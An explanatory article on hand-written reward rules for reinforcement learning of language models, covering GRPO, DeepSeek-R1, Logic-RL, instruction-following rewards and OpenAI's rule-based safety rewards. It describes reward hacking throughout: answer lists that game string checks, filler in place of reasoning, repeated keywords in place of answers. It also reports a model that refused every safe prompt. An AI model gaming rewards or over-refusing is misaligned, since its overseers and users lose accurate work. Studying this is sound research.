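# Hand-written rules as rewards for training language models, and why no single rule fits every task

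## What a rule-based reward is and how it trains a model

A rule-based reward is a score that a program or another model gives to a language model's output, using criteria that people wrote in advance. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model responds to prompts and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The rule may be as short as "the boxed answer equals the key", but it stands in for everything the developer wanted from the response, because the algorithm receives no other information about quality.

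Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of each response sets the reward. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) calls RLVR the standard recipe for training on reasoning tasks. Developers also write rules for tasks that have no answer key, such as deciding how to refuse a dangerous request, and those rules are quite different.

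### One training step

In reinforcement learning, whatever chooses the actions is called the policy. Here, the policy is the language model being trained, and its actions are tokens, the word fragments from which it builds text. Each training step starts with a prompt, such as "You roll two fair dice. What is the probability that their sum is even?" The developer has stored the correct answer, 0.5, as the reference answer. The policy generates several responses, which differ because it draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. A verifier, the program or model that applies the rule, gives a reward of 1 to each response whose answer matches the reference and 0 to any other. An algorithm uses these rewards to update the policy, which then generates the next batch of responses.

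Verma found that generating the responses took most of the time, while scoring them usually took little time (*What Broke & Why*, 2026, a practitioner's book on this kind of training). Real runs handle many prompts at once. DeepSeek's engineers used 32 questions per step and sampled 16 responses to each (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

The workhorse algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It grades every response against the others for the same prompt. If rᵢ is the reward of response i, its advantage is

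Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four responses to the dice question end in 0.5, 6/11, 0.25 and 1/3. (The answer 6/11 comes from treating the eleven possible totals, six of them even, as equally likely.) Only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The variance is (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct response 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

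The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in the first response and lowers it for the tokens in the other three, in proportion to these numbers. A cap, typically about 20 percent, limits how far one step can move a token's probability from its earlier value. Many runs also penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

Wang and colleagues show that the formula simplifies for right-or-wrong rewards. A correct response gets an advantage equal to the square root of the ratio of wrong to right responses, and a wrong one gets minus the inverse of that. One correct response among sixteen therefore gets √15, or about 3.87. The calculation does not use the text of the response, so a correct response gets the same advantage whether the model counted the outcomes properly or guessed. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a guess is correct a quarter of the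 time.

If all four responses are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Implementations then set the advantages to zero to avoid dividing zero by zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward contributes nothing to the update in this case, so only the drift penalty, if there is one, still changes the policy. The reward also contributes nothing when all four responses are correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove more generally that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from a prompt is the contrast between its correct and incorrect responses, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. The standard deviation is largest when half the responses are correct and zero when all are correct or all are wrong.

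Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G responses is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight and a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, this is about 66 percent. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44 percent across the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards these groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) instead drops the division by the standard deviation. The advantages in the dice example would then be 0.75 and −0.25, but the model would still learn nothing from a unanimous group.

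The policy learns whatever separates the rewarded responses from the unrewarded ones in the same group. If a rule gives a good proof and a sloppy one the same score, it doesn't train the policy to write good proofs. A rule whose score depends on an irrelevant feature trains the policy to produce or avoid that feature.

### Three kinds of rule, and the learned alternative

The simplest rules are programs that check a result. In mathematics, the policy writes its final answer in an agreed place, usually a box in the typesetting language LaTeX, and the checking program extracts it and compares it with the reference answer. For code, the checking program runs tests instead of using a single reference answer, since many different programs can be right. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, gives the example of a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number.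 The verifier runs the function on 0, 1 and 10 and returns a reward of 1 if the outputs are 0, 1 and 55.

Other programs check form, such as whether the response puts its working between the required tags or keeps to a length limit. These checks are easy to write and to satisfy. Verma describes a common failure in which the developer adds a small reward for correct format to a larger one for a correct answer. On problems that are still too hard for the policy, every answer is wrong, so the responses in a group can differ only in their format scores. The format score climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. Verma's fix is to count format only when the answer is also correct.

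A simple program can't check some criteria, such as "The refusal contains no judgmental language," which is the kind of criterion OpenAI has used to train models. Instead, a second language model reads the response and decides whether it meets the criterion. This second model is called a model-based verifier, or judge. A list of such criteria, which developers often write for a single prompt, is called a rubric. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a narrower use, in which a model decided whether a free-form answer matched the expected one. Anyone can read the criterion in these cases, but applying it depends on a neural network.

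A learned reward model is trained on preferences between responses, without a written criterion. Its developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a person or an AI labels the better one in each pair. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests a polite apology and a new deadline, while the other says, roughly, that professors have to deal with it. A neural network assigns each response a score, and training adjusts the network until the scores predict the labels. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of preferring the first response is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is its score minus the other's. If the first response scores one point higher, it is therefore preferred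 about 73 percent of the time.

A learned reward model can score a response to any prompt, including prompts unlike those in its training data. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward methods, considers this reuse across tasks the main advantage of learned reward models, and lists bias and the cost of preference data as disadvantages. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, add that a single number doesn't show why one response beat another. With a written rule, a developer can look up what earned the reward.

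### When the check and the intention come apart

The intended reward is the score a response would get if the check measured exactly what the designer wanted. For the dice question, suppose the designer wants a score of 1 for any final answer equal to one half and 0 otherwise, but the verifier only checks whether the last line of the response contains the string "0.5".

A response that ends in "1/2" is correct but gets a reward of 0. This is a false negative, a correct response that the verifier rejects. If three of the four responses end in "1/2" and one ends in "0.5", all four are correct, but the rewards are again 1, 0, 0, 0. The advantages are again 1.73 for the rewarded response and −0.58 for each of the others. The update therefore makes three correct solutions less likely and reinforces writing the answer as a decimal. Verma uses the same pair of answers to show that a policy trained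 with such a verifier learns which answer formats the parser accepts.

The same verifier also produces false positives, which are bad responses that it rewards. It rewards "10.5" because that contains "0.5", but a policy will hardly ever give 10.5 as a probability, and training can reinforce only what the policy samples. The miscounted answer 6/11 is a more natural mistake, and its decimal form, 0.545, also contains "0.5". We call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

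A last line that reads "0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2" would score even higher, because it would earn the reward on every problem whose answer is in the list. A policy that starts writing such lists is reward hacking, which means it raises the reward the verifier computes while doing less of what the designer intended, or none of it. This doesn't require the policy to plan anything, since the update described above is enough to produce the behavior once a few such lists appear in the samples.

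Verma's repair requires the answer to be in a box, rejects any response that does not contain exactly one box, and uses a mathematics library to compare values, so that 1/2 and 0.5 match. This would prevent all the errors above. Requiring exactly one box guards against lists of answers, but it would also create some false negatives by rejecting correct responses that box an intermediate result as well as the answer. If the designer had also wanted to reward sound reasoning, a lucky guess of 0.5 would be a false positive too, and no comparison of final answers could detect it.

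### From text overlap to verifiable rewards

Researchers used written formulas as rewards well before the current generation of models. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) trained small networks on BLEU, which measures how many of the output's word sequences also occur in a reference text, and on ROUGE-2, which measures how many of the reference's word pairs the output reproduces. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) trained a summarizer of news articles on ROUGE-L, a variant that rewards long sequences of words in the same order as the reference. The ROUGE-L score rose from 35.49 to 39.08, but human raters who read summaries of 100 articles lowered their readability score from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10. One high-scoring summary ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." When the team combined the ROUGE-L reward with the older objective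 of predicting the reference text, readability rose to 7.04.

Developers of general assistants then turned to learned reward models, which can score qualities such as politeness or clarity that overlap with a reference text measures poorly. Some methods still relied on checks of correctness, such as STaR (2022), which trained models on reasoning that had led to right answers. The original GRPO run, in DeepSeekMath, used a learned reward model, though that model's training data came from a rule about the correctness of answers. Explicit rules became central again in late 2024 and early 2025. The paper on the open model Tülu 3 coined the name RLVR, OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek-R1 showed how much the approach could achieve, and according to Lambert the whole industry soon gave it priority.

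### Two claims about rules

One claim made for this return to rules is that they resist gaming. DeepSeek's V3 report describes rule-based validation as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and for R1 DeepSeek avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them. The DAPO team gave the same reason for rewarding final accuracy directly. Lambert writes that most setups for mathematics and code do without a learned reward model because models are robust to over-optimization there. *AutoRule* (2025), which extracts rules from a model's reasoning, reports that rule-based rewards also held up against reward hacking in chat, both on data like the training set and on other data.

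The ROUGE result counts against the broad form of the claim, because training on ROUGE, an explicit and deterministic formula, produced worse summaries with better scores. If the rules for mathematics do hold up better, it cannot be only because they are written down. The gap between what they check and the intended reward must also be smaller, or harder for the policy to find.

GRPO accepts any number as a reward, and the 2015 work on BLEU and ROUGE had already noted that one could just as easily use any other metric. But a rule written for one task may not work for another, and Wu's survey describes rewards of this kind as typically task-specific and poor at generalizing. The DAPO team had this problem even within mathematics, where answers came as expressions, formulas and numbers, and comprehensive rules for parsing them all were hard to design. The team had a language model rewrite the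 questions so that a simple rule could check the answers. For example, where the answer had been (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c, which is an integer.

That fix limits the rule to tasks with integer answers. In general, a rule precise enough for a program to apply reliably fits few tasks. A broader rule, such as "the answer is mathematically equivalent to the key" or "the explanation is clear", covers more tasks, but someone or something has to judge whether each response meets it.

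## The reward rules developers have published for different tasks

Developers often publish a reward rule, including its numerical values, in the paper on the model they trained with it. These papers show how much of each rule is specific to one task and what the rule ignores. The fullest account covers two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero went straight from predicting text to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, while R1 had extra training stages to make its answers readable and useful for general requests.

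### The rules behind DeepSeek-R1

For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* adds an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. The first depends on whether the final answer is correct, and the second on whether the response encloses its reasoning in a pair of tags. If each is worth one point, a correct answer without the tags earns as much as a wrong answer with them.

Each kind of prompt needs a different check for correctness. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists 26,000 mathematics questions, for which the verifier scores the final answer 1 or 0. The verifier runs hidden tests of correctness and speed on solutions to 17,000 programming-contest problems. Another 8,000 coding prompts ask the policy to fix a real bug, and the repaired program has to pass unit tests, small automatic checks of its parts.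 The 22,000 science questions are multiple choice with four to eight options, so a random guess earns the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. A further 15,000 prompts are logic problems with a checkable answer.

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine. The rule therefore also limited the data for this part of the training to tasks with a checkable result.

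Tests for code catch only the errors that their inputs trigger. DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems for an earlier stage of R1's training, but the contest sites had not published their tests, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate inputs. DeepSeek threw out any test that a known correct solution failed, then kept the tests that exposed faults in known incorrect solutions. This procedure selects tests for mistakes that earlier programmers made, so a policy that makes new kinds of mistakes could still pass.

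The accuracy rule did train what it measured. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and neither part of the reward measured that. For R1, DeepSeek added a language reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

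The supplement describes a test of this language reward on a smaller model. The share of words in the right language fell steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek kept it anyway because people prefer readable output.

DeepSeek did not use learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking and because retraining the models takes computing power and complicates the training process. Pan and colleagues report that the Qwen2.5-Math developers instead added a learned score to the right-or-wrong reward.

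General requests, such as creative writing or role-playing, have no reference answer, and here DeepSeek did use learned reward models. To train the helpfulness model, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, in random order, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of winning and losing responses so that the model would not favor responses just for being long. DeepSeek trained a second model, for safety, on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user sees, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well.

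DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The supplement describes one run with reward hacking, in which the helpfulness model's score rose over about 700 steps while the share of programming problems the policy solved fell. The supplement's section on reward hacking covers only this learned model, so it doesn't measure how often the policy exploited the written rules.

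### Finding the answer in the response

According to *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), a mathematics verifier extracts an answer, normalizes the text (by removing spaces or units, for instance), and compares it with the reference answer under some definition of equality. Each step depends on the format of the answers in a particular data set.

*Tulu 3* (2024) uses different rules for extracting answers even within mathematics, one for each of its two problem sets. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the verifier takes the last number in the response as the answer. It would misread a response that ends "so she has 12 apples, 3 more than before" as giving the answer 3. For MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, the verifier follows a separate procedure. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer earns 0, and a response that reaches the length limit before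 it finishes gets −10.

*Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centered models, describes a stricter format that avoids some of the guesswork in extracting answers. The response must contain exactly one final-answer statement, introduced by a fixed Arabic phrase. If the phrase is missing or the response breaks off early, the reward is 0 even when the mathematics is right. This makes extraction reliable, but the rule works only for policies that have learned the phrase.

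Search agents, which look up information before they answer, often train on exact match, which requires the answer to be the same string as the reference. *CAS* (2026) combines this with a format score that depends on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer scores 1 in valid format and 0.8 in invalid format. A wrong answer scores 0.2 if the format is valid, 0.1 if the format is invalid but the response marks off an answer, and 0 otherwise. A correct answer therefore always scores higher than a wrong one, which equal weights for correctness and format would not guarantee. The model can still get up to 0.2 for formatting alone on questions it can't answer.

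### How Logic-RL rewrote its format rule

A program can find tags easily, but a policy can satisfy a loose rule about tags in many ways. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The only consistent solution is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. A program generates the puzzles together with their solutions, so reference answers take almost no effort to produce. The training puzzles had three to seven characters, so a blind guess is right only between one time in 8 and one time in 128.

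The format rule was harder to get right. Under early versions, the policy skipped the reasoning section or put its reasoning inside the answer tags. Sometimes it repeated the question or wrote the words "thinking process here" in place of reasoning. It also guessed repeatedly, added irrelevant nonsense to its answer, and resumed reasoning after answering. Xie and colleagues also list correct answers in a layout that the program could not extract, but these are false negatives and only loosely count as reward hacking.

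The developers tightened the rule in several rounds. In the final version, each tag must appear exactly once and in the right order, the reasoning section must contain actual reasoning, and the program must be able to extract the answer. A response that meets the format rule gets 1 point, and any other gets −1. The answer gets 2 points if it matches the solution completely, −1.5 if it doesn't, and −2 if it is missing or unreadable. A well-formatted correct response therefore totals 3, and a well-formatted wrong one −0.5. Because an unreadable answer scores half a point lower than a wrong one, the policy can learn to write readable answers even before it can solve the puzzles.

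Xie and colleagues call the finished system "nearly unhackable". A simple pattern search can enforce the requirements about tags, which supports the claim. The claim has less support for the requirement of genuine reasoning, because a pattern search can reject a known filler phrase but can't recognize reasoning. The reward also didn't account for language, and Chinese words began to appear in English responses during training. Responses with such words generally earned lower answer scores, and the team concluded that a language penalty was needed.

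After the model trained on fewer than 5,000 puzzles, its accuracy was 125 percent higher than before on AIME problems and 38 percent higher on problems from another mathematics competition. The skill carried over to mathematics, but the reward rule could not be used to score those problems because it checks a list of names against a list of identities.

### Language and length

Developers have to add exceptions and choose limits even for rules about language and length, which seem to suit any task because every response has both. *Jais 3* penalizes Latin letters in an Arabic answer and Arabic letters in an English one, but waives the penalty for code and other structured output. Counting letters is simpler than identifying the language of each word, which DeepSeek's rule requires, but it would miss French words in an English answer because both languages use the Latin alphabet.

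*MAGE* (2026), a paper on agents that learn strategies in games and other tasks, penalizes a response for length only if it exceeds half the maximum. The penalty rises linearly from there to 1 point at the maximum, so a response at three quarters of the limit loses half a point. Winning adds 10 points, losing subtracts 10, and an invalid move subtracts 0.5, so even the longest winning response scores far above any losing one.

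*When Rewards Disagree* (2026), a paper on models that reason about video, gives the full length reward to every response under a target length and reduces the reward linearly above it. Even shorter responses get no bonus, because that would reward the policy for cutting reasoning it needs.

Some length rules correct a flaw in another rule. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions people show in video. Its accuracy measure compared the emotion words in the response with the correct ones and ignored synonyms, so each extra word added another chance of a match without a penalty. The model produced long lists of emotions, so the developers multiplied the accuracy reward by a penalty that depends on how many emotion words the response contains compared with the reference.

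### Instructions that a program can count

A program can check some of a user's constraints without a reference answer, such as a limit of 200 words or a requirement that a certain word appear three times. The same word counter works for a recipe and a legal summary. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, contains 25 templates for such constraints, each with a short checking function. These rules are among the most widely applicable that developers have published, but they don't check the quality of the recipe or summary.

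Tülu 3's developers added such constraints to ordinary prompts to create 14,973 of their roughly 30,000 training prompts. After the final training run, which also included the mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 82.4 percent. In experiments with a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model over-optimized the constraints and produced no meaningful content. Traces of the problem remained with a penalty ten times as strong. When a prompt asked for the length of a pen in five paragraphs separated by dividers, the model wrote "Paragraph 1" through "Paragraph 5" without giving a length.

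In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can follow constraints they have not trained on. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 percent on it, although even small models often scored above 80 on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 templates. The team also chose difficult constraints on purpose, which may explain some of the gap.

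They wrote 29 further constraints for training, added IFEval's, and often combined several in one prompt. With this training, a Tülu 3 model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, and its score on IFBench's constraints, which it had not trained on, rose from 25.5 to 44.6. Training on one set of rules thus helped with other rules, but performance on those remained far lower. Models also did worse on a familiar rule if they had trained on a different range of numbers, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used limits of 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked about as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better.

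Despite these gains, the same model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses answered the underlying request, with the constraints removed from the prompt, and it gave higher ratings to the responses from before training. In one example, the prompt asked about a flower shop's best price and required certain keywords, bold text and at least 972 words. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never mentioned a price.

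To remedy this, the team added a learned reward model. A response that satisfies the constraint check gains 1 point if the reward model scores it above 7 and loses 0.5 otherwise. A response that fails the check gets no adjustment, so the policy can't earn the bonus by ignoring the constraints. With this reward, the model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to its starting point, and 86.1 on IFEval. On IFBench, which tests unseen constraints, it scored only 30 and kept less than a quarter of its earlier gain, though the paper describes the loss in instruction following as slight.

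Tülu 3 had earlier reported the opposite for GSM8K, where the verifiable reward worked better alone than with a learned score added. This is probably because checking the final answer to a word problem tests most of what the designer wants, while counting keywords tests very little of it.

*VerIF* (2025) uses code to check countable constraints and a language model to judge those on content and style. With both, the trained model scored 84.5 on IFEval and 72.0 on CFBench, another test of instruction following. Without the judge, it scored 74.7 and 59.0. Without the code, it scored 76.2 and 73.0, so the code mattered for IFEval's countable constraints but made little difference on CFBench.

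The 2026 rule in *Jais 3* uses no judge. It starts from the fraction of constraints that the response satisfies, so three out of four gives 0.75, and subtracts four penalties for repetition, unsuitable length and the wrong script, each between 0 and 1. The repetition penalty is the square of the largest of four statistics, which include the frequency of the most common word and how far a compression program can shrink the text. A value of 0.3 lowers the reward by only 0.09, while 0.9 lowers it by 0.81. Four severe failures also cap the total reward. This rule would heavily penalize the flower-shop response, but not a fluent response on the wrong subject that met the constraints.

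### Databases, computer screens and images

In *Think2SQL*, Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues (2025) trained models to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Under their simplest rule, the verifier runs the model's query and a correct one, then gives 1 if both return the same rows and 0 otherwise.

A second rule gives partial credit by averaging three measures. In the paper's example, the policy's query returns an unrequested column of surnames and leaves out a filter, so it returns too many rows. Half of its columns belong in the answer (0.5), no required column is missing (1), and the row-count comparison gives 0.4. The average is about 0.63, whereas the simple rule would give 0. The total reward is 0.85 times this score, plus 0.10 for correct format and 0.05 for using each of four tags exactly once. With full credit for format and tags, the example earns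 about 0.69.

Partial credit had a modest effect in Papicchio and colleagues' results, although they call it crucial. On the BIRD benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 47.6 percent of questions correctly before training, 55.2 percent after training with the simple rule and 56.1 percent after training with partial credit. On the hardest questions, the model scored slightly higher with the simple rule (40.6 percent) than with partial credit (38.5 percent).

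Both rules can reward a query that is right by coincidence. If a question asks for employees hired since 2020, and those happen to be exactly the employees who work in Paris, a query for the Paris staff returns the same rows. That query would give wrong answers on next year's data.

Agents that operate software through its screen may produce no text to compare, so the verifier inspects the state of the computer afterward. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes an open-weight agent of this kind, gives each task its own checking program. Each program must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference state in which the task is complete. These two tests catch many faulty programs, but not all. If the task is to save a report as a PDF, a program that looks for any new file in the folder passes both. UI-Mate's developers therefore added a second stage that tries to find and repair programs that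 accept the reference state without checking that the instruction was followed.

Answers to image tasks can be partly correct. In *Visual-RFT*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to draw boxes around objects and scored each box by intersection over union, the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. Two boxes of 10 by 10 units, one shifted sideways by 5, share 50 square units and cover 150, so the score is one third. Boxes that score below a threshold count as misses. The reward is the sum of the average score, a confidence reward and a format reward.

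The overlap reward averages over the boxes the model draws, so leaving out an object does not lower it. If a picture shows three dogs, drawing one perfect box earns an overlap reward of 1, while drawing all three with an overlap of 0.8 each earns 0.8. The rule as printed therefore favors drawing only the easiest box. Even so, the model's mean average precision, a standard measure that does count missed objects, rose from 9.8 to 31.3 on categories it had not trained on. A follow-up paper, *Visual-RFT++* (2026), still averages over the model's own boxes.

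The confidence reward has a less visible flaw. The model states a confidence c for each box and earns c if the box matches an object and 1 − c if it doesn't. If the true chance of a match is p, the expected reward is

pc + (1 − p)(1 − c) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)c

For any p above one half, the expected reward is largest at c = 1. A model that is right 60 percent of the time earns an average reward of 0.52 if it states a confidence of 0.6, and 0.60 if it states 1. The rule therefore rewards confidence on the correct side of one half but discourages accurate probabilities.

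### The rules side by side

| Task and source | What the verifier compares | What must be known beforehand | Score range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, *DeepSeek-R1* | Final answer with reference answer | The correct answer | 0 or 1 |
| Mathematics, *Tulu 3* | Extracted answer with reference answer | The correct answer | 0 or 10; −10 if unfinished |
| Code, *DeepSeek-R1* | Program's results with expected results | A set of tests | Pass or fail |
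| Search questions, *CAS* | Answer string with reference string | The answer in its expected wording | 0 to 1, including format |
| Output format, Xie and colleagues | Tags with the required layout | The layout | −1 or 1 |
| Logic puzzles, Xie and colleagues | Stated identities with the solution | The unique solution | −2, −1.5 or 2 |
| Language, *DeepSeek-R1* | Words in the target language with all words | The target language | 0 to 1 |
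| Length, *MAGE* | Response length with a limit | The maximum length | Penalty of 0 to 1 |
| Countable instructions, *Jais 3* | Response with each constraint | The constraints and their numbers | Up to 1, minus penalties |
| Database queries, Papicchio and colleagues | Results of two queries | A correct query and a database | 0 to 1, including format |
| Computer use, *UI-Mate* | Final state with completion criteria | A starting state and a completed one | 0 for the start, 1 for the completed state |
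| Object detection, Liu and colleagues | Drawn boxes with correct boxes | The correct boxes | 0 to 1 for overlap, 0 to 1 for confidence, plus format |

GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group, so a rule that gives 0 or 10 produces the same advantages as one that gives 0 or 1. The scale matters mainly when a developer adds several rewards together, because the relative scales then determine which reward the policy gains most by satisfying.

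The third column shows why the rules don't transfer between tasks. The checks on format, language, length and countable instructions need no reference answer, so they can apply to almost any subject, but a response can pass them without doing the task. The other checks test more directly whether a response does the task, but each depends on something that people or programs prepared for that task.

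### From the printed rule to the trained model

Developers choose what to disclose in their papers, though others sometimes persuade them to add more. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it had used, in response to peer reviewers' comments. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, said that without such disclosure it is very hard to evaluate whether AI systems pose risks.

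Even a complete reward formula isn't enough to predict what a policy will learn. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model to produce process models, formal descriptions of how a procedure runs. The reward combined scores for syntax, meaning and what the paper calls pragmatic quality. With equal weights, the trained model scored 0.926 on syntax. When the researchers raised the weight on syntax to 60 percent, the syntax score fell to 0.662 instead of rising, because the policy had collapsed into a narrow range of outputs that mostly broke the syntax rules.

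Claims that a kind of rule is safe by design have the same weakness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that verifiable rewards remove the errors of a learned reward model, and names one remaining failure, which is that solutions can pass verification without being correct. The lists of emotions and the keywords in place of a price are examples of this failure, but it doesn't include correct answers that the verifier rejects. How often either error occurs depends on the checker, the data and the policy. Measuring it requires running the checker on responses whose correctness is already known, or training a policy against the checker and reading the policy's outputs.

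## A case in detail: OpenAI's written rules for refusing or answering

Requests for bomb-making instructions and messages from people thinking about suicide have no reference answers. Developers traditionally handled such prompts with reward models trained on human preferences. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI replaced much of this human data with written rules. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used such rules since the launch of GPT-4. OpenAI has since changed what it rewards, but Mu, Helyar and colleagues give enough detail to follow a rule from policy to trained model.

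The team complained that instructions for human annotators are hard to convey and expensive to change. In one experiment, some annotators favored responses that answered self-harm prompts with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Correcting such a preference often means relabeling old data or collecting new data, whereas a developer can simply edit a written rule.

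### From policy to yes-or-no statements

The rules start from a content policy, which sorts prompts into categories. The paper uses a simplified example with nine categories in four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behavior policy then assigns one of three response types to each category.

A hard refusal, for requests for things like malware, consists of a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal is for users who talk about harming themselves. The model should acknowledge their feelings and gently encourage them to seek help, but decline to provide methods. The remaining type, compliance, is for ordinary prompts and those that only look dangerous, such as a request to classify a hateful text or a question about stealing a base in baseball.

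Mu and colleagues broke these descriptions down into 21 true-or-false statements, which they call propositions. Examples are that the response contains a short apology, that it criticizes the user's request or values, and that it contains disallowed content. They had observed that language models are more accurate when judging a single proposition than when rating a response against a whole policy.

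The grader is a language model that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful. For each statement, it reads the conversation along with instructions and examples, and it can output only "yes" or "no". The probabilities of those two words give an estimate of how likely the statement is to be true, such as 0.97 or 0.6.

The statements also define five classes of response: ideal, acceptable but flawed in style, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. An unacceptable response still makes sense and contains nothing disallowed. The verifier finds the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant statements, then rescaling the five results to add up to 1. The probabilities of the statements and classes are the features used to compute the reward.

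### From statements to a reward

The total reward for a response is

R_total = R_learned + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here R_learned is the score from a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness alone, each φ is a feature, and each w is its weight. In one variant, the team set the weights by hand and used only the five classes. The ideal class got a weight of 1, the flawed-style class 1/3, the unacceptable and illogical classes −1/3 each, and the disallowed class −1.

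Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb and the model replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Your request is reprehensible." The second sentence is judgmental, which makes a hard refusal unacceptable. If the class probabilities, in the order above, are 0.10, 0.15, 0.70, 0.03 and 0.02, the rules give the response

0.10 + 0.15/3 − 0.70/3 − 0.03/3 − 0.02 ≈ −0.11

Without the second sentence, the probabilities might be 0.90, 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, for a score of about 0.90. A response with working instructions might have a 0.95 probability of being disallowed and a 0.05 probability of being unacceptable, for a score of about −0.97.

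These scores rank the responses correctly, but training uses the sum of the rule score and the reward model's score. A reward model that scores only helpfulness might give the polite refusal 1 point and the instructions 3. The totals would then be 1.90 and 2.03, so training would favor the instructions. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten, which the team also tried, would change the totals to 10.0 and about −6.7. Mu and colleagues found that hand-set weights generally produced more needless refusals than weights fitted to data, although they could also make the model safer.

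To fit the weights, the team had a model write four responses to each prompt. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and a response with the disallowed content. The policy determines which response in each pair is better, and the fitting procedure minimizes a hinge loss:

L(w) = average over pairs of max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

For the polite refusal and the instructions, the original hand-set weights give a loss of 1 + 2.03 − 1.90 = 1.13. The loss reaches zero once the better response scores a full point higher, and increasing the weights after that doesn't reduce it further. This keeps the rules from overwhelming the learned score, which is still needed to distinguish good answers from poor ones on safe prompts. With so few weights, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop.

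During reinforcement learning with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, OpenAI added the rule score to the learned score of every response to a safety-related prompt. Human comparisons affect the policy less directly, because a reward model has to learn the annotators' instructions from examples. OpenAI's first attempt to train on human safety data produced a model that refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the data for safe prompts included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The team added refusals by hand as bad examples and trained again.

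### How the trained models behaved

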